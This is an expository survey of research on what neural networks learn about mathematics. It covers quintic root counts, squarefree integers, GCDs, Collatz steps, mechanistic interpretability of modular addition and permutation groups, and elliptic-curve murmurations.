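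This rule is wrong. The quintic x⁵ − 5x³ + 7x − 2 has four critical points, where its values are about −3.2, −5.4, 1.4 and −0.8. The signs −, −, +, − change twice, so the tree predicts five real roots, but the quintic has only three. Without the −2, the signs are −, −, +, + and the tree predicts three real roots, although the only real root is 0.

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub justify the rule with the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous function that changes sign must cross zero in between. This guarantees a root for every sign change, but there may also be roots left of the first critical point or right of the last. Adding the signs at both ends fixes this. A quintic that starts with x⁵ is negative on the far left and positive on the far right, so the list gets a minus at the start and a plus at the end. The two examples become −, −, −, +, −, + with three changes and −, −,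 −, +, +, + with one, both correct.

The repaired count is exact whenever no critical value is zero. The graph only rises or only falls between neighbouring points on the extended list, so it crosses zero once if its signs at those points differ and not at all if they agree.

Even without the repair, the tree could have done better by predicting five real roots only when the signs changed three times. Five real roots require the signs +, −, +, −, and two changes always mean three real roots. The tree was imitating a network that made many mistakes, so this one may have come from the network.

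The tree describes a network that had received Crit8 as an input, and that network's reliance on Crit8 is weak evidence about the network that saw only coefficients. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub accept that they found the rule only because they had supplied the feature. They still suggest that the coefficient network may have learned something similar, since Crit8 improved networks by 5.6 points, compared with 24.3 for trees. But trees are bad at curved boundaries, so any good feature would help them more. A more direct test would be to give the coefficient network quintics like x⁵ − 5x³ + 7x − 2 and see whether it makes the same mistakes as Crit8.

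Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub tested networks on coefficients up to ten times larger than those in training. On quartics, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 83.1%, while trees given the exact invariants stayed at 100%. They conclude that the networks had learned a geometric approximation and not a symbolic rule. The drop shows that the quartic network was not computing an exact formula, but it leaves open how the network worked inside its training range, because a network that approximated the discriminant there with flat pieces would also diverge from the discriminant outside that range. When they added random noise to the coefficients, both kinds of classifier fell to about 72% on quartics. This test could not distinguish the two, since the noise changes the polynomial's roots but not its label.

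An approximate boundary can be useful even if nobody extracts a rule from it. *Machine learning the real discriminant locus* (2020) also treated the number of real solutions as a classification problem. It used the learned boundary to speed up an equation solver, which could then follow only the paths that lead to real solutions.

### Squarefree integers

Lowry-Duda wanted to see what a network would learn about squarefree integers if it could not easily check for divisibility by 4, 9 and 25. The models were small transformers that received integers up to 10¹³, each as its remainders on division by the first 100 primes. These remainders determine the integer, but they give no obvious way to tell whether 4 divides it without reconstructing the whole number.

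The models predicted whether an integer was squarefree with 70.64% accuracy, against 60.8% for always guessing "squarefree". On the Möbius function they scored 50.98%, against 39.2% for always answering 0. When Lowry-Duda trained and tested them on squarefree integers alone, they could not distinguish +1 from −1. Their success on the Möbius function therefore came entirely from detecting integers with a square factor.

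One possible explanation was that the models were partly reconstructing the integer. Lowry-Duda tested this by training new models on tasks that partial reconstruction should make possible, such as finding the remainder modulo 4 or telling whether the integer lay in the lower half of the range, but these models failed. On the squarefree problem, models that received remainders for the second hundred primes instead of the first did no better than chance, which suggested that a few small primes mattered most. A model that received only the remainders modulo 2 and 3 then scored 70.1%, almost as high as the model that received all 100 remainders.

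This turned a question about a network into one about integers: why should the remainders modulo 2 and 3 be enough for 70%? Most of the answer is parity. Every even squarefree integer is twice an odd squarefree integer, so up to any large limit there are about half as many even ones as odd ones. Since 60.8% of all integers are squarefree, the odd ones make up 40.5% of all integers and the even ones 20.3%. Half of all integers are odd, so:

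- 81.1% of odd integers are squarefree.
- 40.5% of even integers are squarefree.

The best guess from parity alone is "squarefree" for odd integers and "not squarefree" for even ones. The odd integers it gets right make up 40.5% of all integers, and the even ones 29.7%, for a total accuracy of 70.3%. Adding the remainder modulo 3 doesn't help, because it never changes the best guess. An odd multiple of 3 is still squarefree 60.8% of the time, and an even integer that is not a multiple of 3 is squarefree only 45.6% of the time. Lowry-Duda calculated that using divisibility by the first 25 primes raises the total only to 70.34%. The model's accuracy of 70.64% is higher by about as much as chance would produce on the 20,000 test integers in the table of results.

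The full model's errors show that it did not simply use parity, even though the totals match. The parity rule recognises 67% of squarefree integers and 76% of the others. By Lowry-Duda's counts, the model recognised 78% and 59%, so it must have answered "squarefree" for many even integers. This barely reduces accuracy if it chooses the right ones. For example, 48.5% of the even integers not divisible by 3, 5 or 7 are squarefree, so either answer is right about half the time. The errors fit Lowry-Duda's broader explanation, in which the model relies on divisibility by many small primes and parity provides most of the predictive power.

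The 50.98% accuracy on the Möbius function is consistent with Pozdnyakov's theorem that certain networks do no better than always answering 0, because the theorem concerns squared error. If a network can detect that an integer is squarefree but not whether the value is +1 or −1, answering 0 still gives the lowest expected squared error, so detecting square factors does not help. Pozdnyakov expects transformers, which the theorem does not cover, to fail as well. Lowry-Duda has challenged others to predict the sign with more than 51% accuracy from inputs that are quick to compute.

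Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026), in *Arithmetic functions and learning theory*, give another reason to expect difficulty. They place the Möbius function, restricted to squarefree integers up to R, in a large class of functions. Any method guaranteed to learn every function in that class, however the examples are distributed, needs a number of examples at least proportional to R. This worst-case result does not exclude a method that learns the Möbius function alone from fewer examples.

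### Greatest common divisors

A model can also be accurate without using anything like the standard algorithm. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained transformers on pairs of integers up to a million, written as digits in a chosen base. In base 10, the best model was right on 84.7% of random pairs, but when Charton tested each greatest common divisor from 1 to 100 separately, it got only 13 of them right. It could still score well on random pairs because most of them have a small greatest common divisor. The probability that two random integers have a greatest common divisor of k is about 0.608/k², so about 61% of pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1.

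Its wrong answers followed a pattern. Nearly all pairs with greatest common divisor 7 got the answer 1, those with 12 got 4, those with 15 got 5, and those with 30 got 10. The model could recognise the divisors 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, each multiplied by 1, 5 or 25, and it answered with the largest one that divided both numbers. Thirteen of these products are at most 100, and the probability that a pair's greatest common divisor is one of them is about 84%, close to the measured accuracy.

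The list depends on the base. In base 10, you can tell from a number's last digits whether 2, 5 and some of their powers divide it, but not whether 3 does. In base 11, the model recognised only 1 and 11. In base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, it got 38 divisors right and scored 96.8%. With much longer training, models in large bases learned to recognise other small primes one at a time, often abruptly. In base 1000, accuracy on pairs with greatest common divisor 3 went from 0.2% to 93% in five rounds of 300,000 examples. Charton compares the process to a sieve and finds no relation to Euclid's algorithm, the usual way of computing greatest common divisors by repeated division.

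Charton then changed the training data so that every divisor from 1 to 100 was equally common. In base 10, accuracy on random pairs was 81% after one round of training and 6% after the next, although the model got 14 divisors right both times. The model still sorted the pairs into the same groups. One group contained all pairs whose greatest common divisor was not divisible by 2 or 5, such as 1, 3, 7 or 9. The model's answer for this group was 1 in one round, a mixture of 11 and 19 in the next, and then 73.

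In the original data, 1 was by far the most common divisor in that group, so it was the best answer for the whole group. When the divisors were equally common, no answer was better than another. The original rule, to answer with the largest recognised divisor, was therefore partly an artefact of the training data, because the sorting reflected the digits of the numbers but the answer for each group depended on how often each divisor occurred.

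### Collatz sequences

A Collatz sequence replaces an even number n by n/2 and an odd number by (3n + 1)/2. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied a longer step that starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until it is odd again. The sequence 7, 11, 17, 26, 13 shows that the long successor of 7 is 13. The calculation has two loops, here with three upward steps and one halving. Predicting the successor is not a classification problem, because it can take millions of values, but a wrong answer gives more information than a wrong label would.

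Fifty-six transformers were trained on odd numbers up to 10¹², one for each base from 2 to 57. Accuracy reached 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32 but only 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. The networks nevertheless succeeded and failed on much the same numbers. Those for bases 15 and 17 were both right or both wrong on 98% of the test examples.

To find out which numbers these were, Charton and Narayanan grouped them by their remainders modulo powers of 2, or equivalently by their last binary digits. Each network was right on over 95% of some groups and under 1% of the others, and all the networks learned the groups in the same order. These were the first four:

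| Last binary digits | Upward steps | Halvings | Example | Share of odd numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 9, 14, 7 | 25% |
| 1011 | 2 | 1 | 11, 17, 26, 13 | 12.5% |
| 1101 | 1 | 2 | 13, 20, 10, 5 | 12.5% |
| 00111 | 3 | 1 | 7, 11, 17, 26, 13 | 6.25% |

The shares explain the accuracies. A network that had learned only the first group scored 25%, one that had learned two scored about 37%, and those that had learned all four scored about 56%.

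The first ending is easy to check. A number whose binary form ends in 01 has the form 4m + 1. One upward step gives 6m + 2, and halving gives 3m + 1, which is odd exactly when m is even. In that case the original number ends in 001. Charton and Narayanan proved more generally, without relying on the networks, that if a number needs k upward steps and k′ halvings, its last k + k′ + 1 binary digits determine both. This is simple for k, which is the number of ones at the end, but less obvious for k′. They credit the experiments with suggesting the result for k′, although related binary sequences appear in earlier work on the Collatz problem.

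On most of the remaining numbers, the base-27 network made the correct upward steps but stopped halving too soon. A long successor is always odd, but a quarter of the network's answers were even, and these made up 88% of its errors. With random guessing, about half of the errors would have been even. Charton and Narayanan divided each wrong answer by the right one, and in about three quarters of cases the result was exactly 2, 4, 8 or another power of 2, as expected when one or more halvings are missing.

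After one upward step, for instance, the base-27 network could handle up to three halvings. The number 53 needs four: 53, 80, 40, 20, 10, 5. A network that follows this pattern outputs 10 instead of 5. On numbers with more upward steps than it had learned, the network usually gave the output expected from the longest first loop it could handle, followed by a single halving.

Across all the bases, over 90% of failures came from correct arithmetic with the wrong loop lengths. Charton and Narayanan conclude that the networks had trouble with the length of the loops, not the arithmetic inside them. They also conclude that none had learned a general algorithm, since even the best failed when the first loop was long enough. In base 24, for example, the network was always wrong on numbers that needed eleven or more upward steps.

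### What the answers leave undecided

Charton and Narayanan's findings account for nearly all of the networks' answers, and they describe them as a full account of the algorithms the networks learned. But the findings don't explain how a network finds the last binary digits of a number written in base 27, which Charton and Narayanan call a mystery. When they trained separate transformers to convert numbers from one base to another, only 8 of 108 reached 98% accuracy, all between closely related bases, such as from 4 to 8. The Collatz networks need only the last few binary digits, so they may find them without a full conversion.

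Another of their experiments shows why a failed task is weak evidence. They trained networks to predict only the two loop lengths, which should be easier than predicting the successor. In odd bases these networks never got beyond 25%, because they always answered 1 for both lengths. Yet networks of the same size distinguished many more loop lengths in the same bases when trained to predict the successor. Charton and Narayanan suspect that training gets stuck on answering 1 and 1 because this gets at least one of the two lengths right in 75% of cases.

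By the same reasoning, Lowry-Duda's models might have failed to find remainders modulo 4 because of how they were trained, so their failure does not rule out reconstruction in the original model. Lowry-Duda calls such models "one-sided oracles" because a success shows that the inputs contain information about the answer, but a failure may only mean that the model was too small or badly trained. The case for the small-prime explanation rests on the success with two remainders and on the calculation that accounts for it.

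How much a wrong answer reveals also depends on the type of answer. When a quintic classifier wrongly answers "five", nothing in that answer explains the error, so a researcher has to look for a pattern in the inputs that fail. In the Collatz study, researchers could identify the missing halvings directly by dividing the wrong answer by the right one. That comparison needed only correct answers, which a computer can supply even for a property nobody understands, but recognising that binary endings mattered took some knowledge of Collatz sequences.

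A classifier's answers can refute a proposed rule, as a single quintic does for the distilled tree, but they cannot distinguish two procedures that always give the same answer. In base 2, Charton's model answers with the largest power of 2 that divides both numbers. It could count the trailing zeros of each number and take the smaller count, as Charton supposes, or compare the two numbers digit by digit from the right until either has a 1. Both procedures give the same answer for every pair, so telling them apart requires looking inside the network.

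## Known rules, judged from inside the network

Since 2023, several teams have looked inside small networks trained on algebraic operations, such as adding hours on a clock or performing one rearrangement after another. Each operation has a complete table of right answers that a computer can check in seconds. The teams recovered procedures detailed enough to write down and test, but they sometimes found different procedures in the same kind of network.

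### Adding by rotation

Addition modulo a prime p keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by p, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of inputs. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 4 comes after 3, yet it learned to add nearly all the other pairs correctly.

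A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network instead placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles. The angle of a number a is 360° × ka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Writing A, B and C for the angles of the inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the procedure has three steps:

1. Look up the cosine and sine of A and B.
2. Multiply and combine them to get cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
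3. Give each candidate the score cos(A + B − C), which equals cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. It is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, the angles are 154.3° and 257.1°. Their cosines are −0.901 and −0.223, and their sines are 0.434 and −0.975. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.201 + 0.423 = 0.623 (after rounding) and a sine of −0.097 + 0.878 = 0.782. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the angle of 1. The candidates' scores at this and two other frequencies are:

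| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic. But modulo 113, a single frequency of 1 gives the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a small error could make a wrong answer score highest. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

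### Removing frequencies

A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. This is only a correlation, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five lowered the loss by 70%, though it was already very small at 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

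Nanda and colleagues also looked one layer earlier, at the 512 neurons whose activity determines the output. They tested ten directions in this activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these ten halved the loss. Removing them and keeping the rest raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability, so the network depended on these cosines and sines rather than merely containing them.

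The network first memorised its training pairs, which took about 1,400 passes through the data. It began to generalise only after about 9,400, a delayed jump known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network could do using the five frequencies alone, and found that the circular procedure had been forming gradually in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measure most completely. It adds that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages, so they have to work out the final procedure before they can track its growth.

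### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a similar network can add by a different method. An ordinary transformer's attention layer combines information from its inputs using weights that depend on those inputs, which lets it multiply quantities, as step 2 requires. Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one ordinary and one with fixed attention weights that averaged the two inputs.

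Averaging two points on a circle gives their midpoint. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the midpoint lies at 205.7°. Doubling that angle gives 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, again the angle of 1. The network can double an angle t without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues called this procedure the pizza because it sorts midpoints into slices of a disc. They called the earlier procedure the clock.

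The two procedures favour the same answers, but with different strength. The pizza's score also depends on how far the midpoint is from the centre. For the four pairs that add up to 1 modulo 7, with k = 1, the right answer scores:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

The fixed-attention network showed this dependence on the difference between the inputs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced its input to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Its accuracy with one circle was 32.8%, because points on opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint near the centre, where all the slices meet. Accuracy rose to 91.4% with three circles, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

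Zhong and colleagues gradually allowed attention to vary, and the networks changed sharply from the pizza procedure to the clock procedure. But these two procedures do not cover all successful networks. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the procedures of those networks for later work.

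Zhong and colleagues verified the doubling step by trying every input, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later set out to explain how the neurons carry it out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock, the pizza and other solutions are all versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from several of its remainders, each of which rules out most candidates. The table for 3 + 5 works in a similar way: frequency 1 favours 0, 1 and 2, frequency 2 favours 1, 4 and 5, and frequency 3 favours 1, 3 and 6, so only 1 is favoured by all three. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes a network's particular frequencies to the random values its neurons start with.

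Whether the clock and the pizza count as one procedure therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. Both add angles, but only one multiplies its inputs, and a mathematician looking for a rule may not care about that difference.

### Composing permutations

The integers modulo a prime form a group under addition, meaning that the operation is associative, there is an identity element, and every element has an inverse. The 120 permutations of five objects also form a group, where the operation is performing one permutation after another. Unlike in addition, the order matters, since swapping the first and second objects and then the second and third gives a different result from doing the swaps in reverse order.

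In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks compose group elements by multiplying matrices. The matrices come from a representation, which assigns one to each element so that the product of two elements' matrices is the matrix of their composition. To compose a and b, the network looks up and multiplies their matrices, then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹. When c = ab, this is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace, so the right answer gets the highest score. For addition modulo 113, the matrices for a, b and c are rotations by angles A, B and C, and the trace is 2 cos(A + B − C), so the clock is a special case of this method.

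The simplest matrix for a permutation of five objects is a 5-by-5 grid of zeros and ones. Its trace counts the objects that stay in place, so the trace for abc⁻¹ counts how many objects c sends to the right place. The right candidate scores 5, and one that gets two objects wrong scores 3. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used a 4-by-4 version, called the standard representation, whose trace is always lower by 1. It also used the sign, which records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps.

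Together, these two traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and removing the rest left the loss unchanged. Removing the standard matrix for ab from the neurons' activity raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 networks from different random starting points and found that they learned different representations, and different numbers of them. The networks learned the standard representation much more often than another of the same size, which is puzzling because the other would have performed better for the same total weight.

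### A second explanation of the same network

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron took only a few distinct input values, which corresponded to cosets. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, such as the set of all permutations that send object 1 to place 5.

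One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether performing x and then y sends 1 to 5. This happens exactly when x sends 1 to the place that y sends to 5. The neuron adds one number that depends on x and another that depends on y:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from x, if x sends 1 to this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number from y, if y sends this place to 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

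The sum is zero exactly when the places match. A ReLU unit also outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, the combined permutation does not send 1 to 5. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of object and place, and their results determine the permutation.

The two explanations can produce the same ranking. Suppose the tests are on-off switches and a candidate loses a point for every object it sends to a place that a test has ruled out. It then loses one point for each object it gets wrong, while the trace of the 5-by-5 matrix gives it one point for each object it gets right, so the rankings match. In this case, output scores alone would not show whether the network uses matrices or cosets. Stander and colleagues wrote that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult" to do this kind of research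 and be confident of the conclusions.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU units multiply matrices, and the coset account allowed many choices of weights, some of which would not work.

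In the joint account, the standard representation permutes five vectors that are evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, like the corners of a tetrahedron with one dimension more. The network needs a neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors, b and b′. For inputs x and y, the score of a candidate z is

−Σ (b · Mb′) ReLU(a · (b − b′)),

where the sum runs over all 25 pairs, a is a fixed vector and M is the matrix for x⁻¹zy⁻¹. If z is right, M is the identity. The five pairs with b = b′ then contribute nothing, because ReLU(0) is 0, and for unit vectors every other pair has b · b′ = −1/4, which makes the total positive. If z is wrong, M moves some of the vectors onto others. The product b · Mb′ is then 1 for some pairs that do contribute, unless a happens to treat those vectors alike, and this lowers the score.

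This formula is an explicit rule for composing permutations, and it also solves the puzzle about the representations. The standard representation permutes a set of five vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the other representation has ten vectors and needs 100 neurons.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

To choose between the explanations, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method is based on the idea that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. It scores an explanation on how short a proof it allows, which Gross and colleagues estimate by the amount of computation, and on how close the proved minimum accuracy comes to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats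 these scores as formal tests of an explanation's simplicity and accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay exponentially more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number that gets the most attention. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. On average, the proofs gave:

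| Proof | Approximate operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check each pathway through the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what the pathways do | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proved accuracy falls because the explanation doesn't account for small irregularities in the weights. A proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a central difficulty for larger networks.

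For permutations, Wu and colleagues' program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong answer. It then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer's lead is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right on that input. A false explanation can lower the proved accuracy, but can't raise it above the network's real accuracy.

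They applied this to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. Running every input took 2.20 seconds per network and gave a mean accuracy of 100%. The proof from the joint account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of that half differed from the joint account, for example because they lacked neurons for some of the pairs. Among the 55 networks without such differences, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of the 100 networks.

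That last result shows that the coset explanation, as Wu and colleagues formalised it, leaves out too much to guarantee that the network works. It does not refute the explanation, because turning a description in words into a program involves choices, and they acknowledge that some of theirs may have been too pessimistic. A tight bound from a short proof is much stronger evidence for an explanation, although a different explanation might allow an equally good proof.

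### Explanations that pass the same tests

Ablations and similar interventions also have limits as evidence. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account by changing the networks' internal activity and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results again favored it. Passing these tests therefore did little to confirm an explanation, although failing them could have shown that it was wrong.

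*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in general, meaning that the evidence singles out one explanation from its rivals. It reports that several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. Access to the weights narrows the choice of rules but doesn't always reduce it to one. A test that only one of the candidate explanations should pass is more useful than several that they all should pass. For example, Zhong and colleagues measured the network's scores, for which the pizza and the clock made different predictions.

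Researchers have also studied theoretically what training must produce. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that gradient descent finds the irreducible representations of a finite group, which are the ones that do not split into smaller representations. The full paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), analyses two-layer networks that train on the complete table, so it addresses where the matrices come from but not how a network generalises to pairs it has never seen. Other researchers still find cosets. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues (2026) studied groups whose elements are lists of remainders modulo a prime. They describe neurons that respond only to coset structures, within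 an overall procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem.

### Multiplication without inverses

The matrix procedure scores a candidate c using its inverse, so it works only if every element has one. Under multiplication modulo a composite number, some elements have no inverse. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 are both 12, so multiplication by 3 cannot be undone. A set with an associative operation and an identity, but not necessarily inverses, is called a monoid.

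In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to multiply modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. They propose that it sorts numbers by their greatest common divisor with 165 and applies the matrix procedure within each class. For example, modulo 15, the numbers whose greatest common divisor with 15 is 3 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. They form a group with 6 as its identity, since multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged. To test whether 4 × 3 = 12, a network using this method can multiply 4 × 3 by the inverse of 12, which is 3 because 12 × 3 = 36 = 6. This gives 36 = 6, which is the identity, so 12 passes. The candidate 9 is its own inverse, and 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 = 3, so it fails.

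In the trained network, the learned numbers for each class occupied fewer dimensions than those for random sets of the same size. In every class large enough to analyse, a few frequencies explained over 94% of the variance in these numbers. The proposed formula explained between 71.2% and 99.4% of the variance in the output scores. The fit was worst for the 80 numbers that have inverses, where the procedure reduces to the one Chughtai and colleagues had described. Chen and colleagues call their evidence "only correlational" and leave ablation and activation patching for later. Given the dispute over permutations, good fits like these make the proposal plausible but do not establish it. The proposal also covers only squarefree moduli, because for other moduli some classes do not form groups.

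### Looking for concepts instead of procedures

Reverse-engineering even one small network takes a lot of work. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers could extract general facts about a group without first recovering the network's whole procedure. They trained networks on modular addition, permutations and the symmetries of polygons, then looked for three concepts.

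Commutativity means that a + b equals b + a. A perfectly accurate network satisfies this trivially, so Kvinge and colleagues looked at imperfect ones. During training, a network's answers for a + b and b + a agreed more often than its answers for other pairs with equal sums, and its internal activity for them was also more similar. When they left one element out of the training data, the answers for the two orders of a pair containing it still agreed more often than independent guesses would. They conclude that the networks learned some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one. They note that part of the effect may come from the architecture, because a transformer uses the same learned numbers for an element in either position. A network that averages its inputs, like the pizza network, would treat a + b and b + a alike from the start, apart from any position markers.

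They found no sign that networks treat the identity element as special. Accuracy on sums such as a + 0 rose along with accuracy on everything else, and no network could reliably predict a + 0 for a number it had never seen. This is a hard test, because each number is an arbitrary symbol to the network, and only elimination could link an unseen input symbol to its output symbol. A special rule may also be unnecessary with the clock, because 0 has an angle of 0° and the ordinary procedure therefore leaves the other number unchanged.

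Kvinge and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup, such as the even permutations. The probes generally did much better on real subgroups than on random sets of the same size, although nothing in the training data had identified the subgroups. But results varied between equally accurate networks, so a researcher who probed only one might miss a subgroup. In transformers trained on permutations of five objects, probes could find the even permutations if the network had taken more than 100 passes through the data to learn the task, but not if it had taken 20 to 50.

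### Knowing where to look

These studies are the best evidence that researchers can recover a complete rule from a network's weights. For some networks, researchers can state the rule, trace it from layer to layer, and use it to prove that the network is accurate. But they already knew the relevant mathematics when they started. Nanda and colleagues saw the five frequencies after applying a Fourier transform, the standard tool for breaking a pattern into waves. Chen and colleagues had to sort the numbers into classes and reorder each class by its generators before the waves appeared. Stander and colleagues found their first clue in a neuron whose values matched the cosets of a 20-element subgroup, a pattern that would mean little to someone who didn't know about the subgroup.

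Kvinge and colleagues accept that their design avoids the main difficulty, knowing what to look for. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) makes the same point about earlier work on modular addition and finite groups, where the solution was already well known and interpretability supplied evidence that the network had learned it. The paper itself studies an infinite group, but one that also has a known algorithm, published in 1993. With an unsolved problem, a researcher would not know in advance which transform, ordering or subgroup would make the network's pattern visible.

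## Elliptic curves: a known heuristic and a new pattern in the same data

The rank of an elliptic curve is harder to compute than a remainder or a composition of permutations, because nobody has proved that any algorithm computes it for every curve. Classifiers still predict it with about 99% accuracy for many of the curves in large databases, using only counts of solutions modulo primes. Researchers trying to explain this accuracy found a heuristic that number theorists already used and a new pattern, now called murmurations.

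### Points, ranks and L-functions

The elliptic curve y² + y = x³ − x has infinitely many rational solutions, including (2, 2), (6, 14) and (1/4, −5/8). A geometric rule combines any two solutions into another. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions from which this rule generates all the rest, apart from a finite set. This curve has rank 1. The curve y² + y = x³ + x² + x has rank 0 because its only rational solutions are (0, 0) and (0, −1).

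Counting solutions modulo a prime p is much easier, since there are only p² pairs to try. The count is usually close to p, and a_p is p minus the count. Modulo 11, for example, y² + y = x³ − x has 16 solutions, so a₁₁ = −5. Modulo a few primes, the curve crosses itself or forms a sharp point. The conductor, N, is a whole number whose prime factors are exactly those primes, and it is used to measure the curve's complexity. The two example curves have conductors 37 and 19.

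The L-function L(E, s) is the sum of a_n/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, where simple rules determine each a_n from the a_p, for instance a₆ = a₂a₃. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture predicts that near s = 1 this function behaves like a constant times (s − 1)^r, where r is the rank. Mathematicians have proved this when the exponent is 0 or 1. A functional equation relates L(E, s) to L(E, 2 − s), with a sign w = ±1 called the root number. The exponent is even if w = 1 and odd if w = −1, so w alone separates rank 0 from rank 1.

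### From a classifier to murmurations

By 2020, Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver could tell rank 0 from rank 1 with over 97% accuracy, using logistic regression on 500 values of a_p. Logistic regression gives each input a fixed weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Several experts pointed out that the root number would be enough to separate these ranks, although it was not clear how to compute it from finitely many a_p. In *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2022), He, Lee and colleagues therefore added curves of rank 2, which should have the same root number as those of rank 0. With 20,000 curves of each rank, the method separated ranks 0 and 1 with 96.1% accuracy and ranks 0 and 2 with 99.6%, so the root number could not be the whole explanation.

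They also used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the inputs that varies most across a dataset and ignores the labels. On 8,600 curves with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000, this sum separated the two ranks well. When they plotted its weights in order of p, the points followed a smooth, decaying wave. To find a reason, they averaged the a_p themselves. For a set F of curves with the same rank and with conductors in a chosen range, the murmuration average at p is

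(1/|F|) Σ a_p(E), summed over the curves E in F.

The set contains one curve from each isogeny class, a family of related curves that share every a_p and the same rank.

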